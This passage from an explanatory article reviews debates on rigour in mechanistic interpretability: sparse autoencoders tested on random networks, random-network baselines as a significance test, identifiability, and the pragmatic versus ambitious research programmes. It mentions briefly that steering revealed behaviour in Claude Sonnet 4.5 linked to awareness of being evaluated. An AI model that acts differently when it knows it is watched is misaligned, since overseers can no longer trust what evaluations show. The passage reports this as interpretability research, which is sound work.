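- one with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each set of weights;
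- one with the same replacement, except that it kept the trained vectors that represent words;
- the original model as it was before training.

The control was the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a word. This destroys any stable connection between a word and the activations.

For each autoencoder, a larger language model described 100 randomly chosen features. It was then given passages with some words marked and classified whether the marks showed where the feature was active. Heap and colleagues scored these judgements on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect judgement gets 1. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. Features from randomised versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, so the problem grew with model size.

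Descriptions of features in random networks are often true. One feature of an untrained model responded to the word "papers", and its description was about that word. A random network gives each word its own pattern of activations, which an autoencoder can pick out. The word does cause the feature to activate, but this does not show that the model learned a concept of papers or uses one to produce its output.

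Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many words but still had accurate descriptions. In the randomised models, features mostly responded to one word or a few, and the more words a feature responded to, the worse its description tended to be. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score for descriptions isn't evidence that sparse autoencoders find something of interest in trained models, not that they find nothing.

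The result may also be specific to text. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Rare words already carry a lot of meaning before a network processes them, while a useful idea in chess depends on how several pieces are arranged.

Méloux and colleagues found several accounts of untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. Those networks did compute the gate, so there was something to explain, and finding an account of one is not a mistake. The result confirms that a network can have many acceptable accounts even without training.

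### Testing against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. A researcher applies her method to the trained network and calculates a score, T. She then applies the same method to B networks with the same architecture and random weights. Her p-value is

p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. With 20, it is 1/21, which is still below the usual 5% threshold.

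The paper tests three published kinds of probe in this way, each with 100 random networks. Two of the tests use BERT, a language model from 2018, and the third uses a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

| Property | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer clearly better | No layer significantly better, though the difference grows in later layers |
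| Parts of speech, such as noun or verb (BERT) | Highest accuracy in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better, by much less |
| Latitude and longitude of named places (Pythia) | About 100 standard deviations better, even for the vectors that enter the first layer | About 25 standard deviations better in the final layers |

The two figures for places come from different parts of the model, so they don't mean that the effect shrank by exactly three quarters. They are also measured in standard deviations of a baseline's scores, and those deviations can be very small. R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe can predict, is a more concrete measure. It was about 0.45 for the vectors entering the first layer and fell to about 0.38 after they passed through random layers. Most of the geography a probe could read was therefore already in the word vectors,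 and the trained layers improved only slightly on the random ones.

Comparing a probe's results on the trained network with its results on random networks roughly separates what the network computes from what its input already contains, which a comparison with guessing can't do. But the network may still use a property that fails this test. A probe can read income perfectly from the loan network's hidden units, but it could usually do the same if the weights were random, because A can still be recovered from most random mixtures of A and B. Income would therefore fail the test, even though every decision depends on it. The test shows whether training made a property easier to read, but an intervention is still needed to find out whether the network uses it.

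Researchers can also keep the trained word vectors and randomise only the later layers, as in the test on places, to see what those layers add. They can shuffle the labels to see whether a probe could have memorised its training examples. For a large model, the paper suggests options that need less compute, such as rotating the activations of one layer at random.

Random networks can't reveal every kind of error. The paper separates four kinds that people often group as "fragility", and the table gives an example of each from the loan network.

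| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result could change with another sample or random seed | A researcher samples ten applicants, and there is a 35% chance that A = B for all of them |
| Misspecification | Even the best permitted explanation fits badly | She considers only rules based on postcode, and the best of them matches 90% of decisions |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | {h1} and {h2} score the same |
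| Mismatch between measure and claim | She measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A probe reads postcode from h3, and she concludes that the network uses postcode |

More data reduces estimation error, and comparison with random networks exposes many mismatches, but neither helps with {h1} and {h2}. The paper therefore treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem.

### Stating the assumptions

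Joshi and colleagues think researchers should state the assumptions under which their evidence would single out one account. They draw on causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the variables behind a set of observations. Mathematicians have proved that this is impossible in general without further structure or assumptions. A sparse autoencoder finds features that reconstruct the activations well, but this doesn't rule out another set of features that would do equally well.

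Their main example is the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of inputs that differ in some unknown concepts. Suppose that changing a text's sentiment moves two activations by (2, 0), and changing its topic moves them by (0, 3). If some pairs differ only in sentiment and others only in topic, the differences lie along two lines. A method can recover both lines, but it can't determine which one represents sentiment or what unit to measure it in. Statisticians call such concepts identifiable up to permutation and scaling. If sentiment and topic always change together, every difference is (2, 3), and the method finds one combined concept, no matter how many such pairs it learns from.

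With such a guarantee, a researcher knows beforehand which examples she needs. Joshi and colleagues add that it holds whatever the size of the model, so it can reduce the number of experiments needed. But the guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, and they accept that someone has to check this where people use the model. Méloux and colleagues suspect that the necessary assumptions may not always be realistic. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows why assumptions are unavoidable, since almost any algorithm can pass if the translation of the activations can be arbitrarily complicated.

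Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that methods without guarantees can work. They cite concepts from a chess program that helped grandmasters improve, and changes to activations that make a model refuse requests. But they argue that to predict when such a success will carry over to new conditions, people need to know which other explanations are compatible with it.

### Judging by results

Another response is to judge interpretability by whether it helps with a problem, rather than by whether it finds the one true mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team now works directly on problems that it considers important for making advanced AI go well, and chooses those it is best placed to solve. It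 measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a goal that can't be measured directly. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda emphasised that these tasks should be testable on today's models.

The post also advises researchers to try simple methods first and to design something more complicated only if these fail. The simple methods include prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, training a probe, and steering (pushing the activations in a chosen direction).

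Experience with sparse autoencoders makes this advice attractive. If an autoencoder had found the variables a model really uses, a probe built on those features should keep working on new data. Two 2025 studies, by Heindrich and colleagues and by Kantamneni and colleagues, tested autoencoder features as probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites both as evidence that sparse autoencoders often fail to generalise to other settings or tasks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review of the pragmatic approach, describes a success with steering, a simpler tool, which brought out behaviour in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 connected with its awareness of being evaluated. The reviewer thinks more elaborate methods would miss this behaviour.

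On this view, incompatible explanations are not necessarily a problem. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They also describe how Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search against the charge that it can work through dormant pathways. Wu and colleagues argued, in part, that the method's explanations still let people predict and control the model.

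Critics object to the choice of target. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* warns that, by Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people start to optimise it, so the harder a team works on a proxy task, the further the task may drift from the goal it stands for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes the pragmatic view as keeping the tools of interpretability research while judging success by a chosen downstream metric. It grants that this view is appealing but calls it "quietly broken". In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for using them, and that nobody could have asked Newton or Darwin for one.

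In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. He thinks this would make it much easier to find out what is going on inside them, and he cites recent progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* replies to both Gao and Nanda. It agrees with the pragmatists that research needs to start from actual behaviour and data, but argues that both positions are incomplete.

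*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to the pragmatists but points out that practical benchmarks can mislead too. Without a comparison with random networks and an estimate of uncertainty, a score that looks useful may be no more meaningful than the dead salmon's apparent brain activity. The paper also argues that people who believe in one true algorithm need identifiability just as much, because otherwise they can't know they have found it.

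The loan network suggests that a practical task can separate rival accounts when success depends on an intervention about which they disagree. If the bank wants a monitor that predicts approvals, a probe that reads the postcode from h3 passes this proxy task, although it would do much worse with a different mix of applicants. If the task is instead to stop the network from using income, an engineer who thinks the circuit is {h1} will switch off h1 and find that no decision changes. She then knows, without any theory of identifiability, that her circuit was incomplete.

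### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, also want interpretability to be useful, but they argue that it first has to meet scientific standards. Two models can get the same benchmark score although one relies on sound reasoning and the other on a shortcut. An explanation could reveal the difference if people could trust it. They ask for three properties, each linked to a use:

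- Falsifiable claims help engineers repair a known fault, because an experiment can show whether they changed the right thing.
- A reproducible interpretation stays the same across repeated runs and on new kinds of input. People need this to detect faulty reasoning behind answers that look fine.
- A predictive interpretation tells people which inputs will cause trouble before anyone has seen the model fail.

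In one study of knee X-rays, experts corrected the medical concepts that a model had detected, and the model's results improved significantly. But experts had specified those concepts in advance, and such concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks.

They argue that features more often fall short. Changing one feature may affect several behaviours, the same change may work on one input and not on a similar one, and several features may seem to control the same behaviour. They cite a 2024 study in which an autoencoder trained on chat conversations found a feature connected with refusing requests, but the result didn't carry over when the same language model processed ordinary web text.

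Their most detailed example is a model that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and uses the masculine form for the doctor. Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that a neuron controlling the masculine form is active for all of them. The neuron could be responding to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person's gender, which would be correct grammar. A researcher can't tell which from sentences like those in the training data, just as they can't separate income from postcode using applicants with A = B. They need a sentence about a man with another job or a woman who is a doctor.

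The three standards are sensible, but an explanation can be reproducible across repeated runs without being unique. For an approved applicant, a circuit search that removes the loan network's units one at a time and always starts with h2 will return {h1} on every run. An explanation is less likely to pass a test of prediction by luck. Someone who accepts {h1} as the explanation will expect the bank to refuse every applicant once h1 is switched off, but the bank will still approve half of them.
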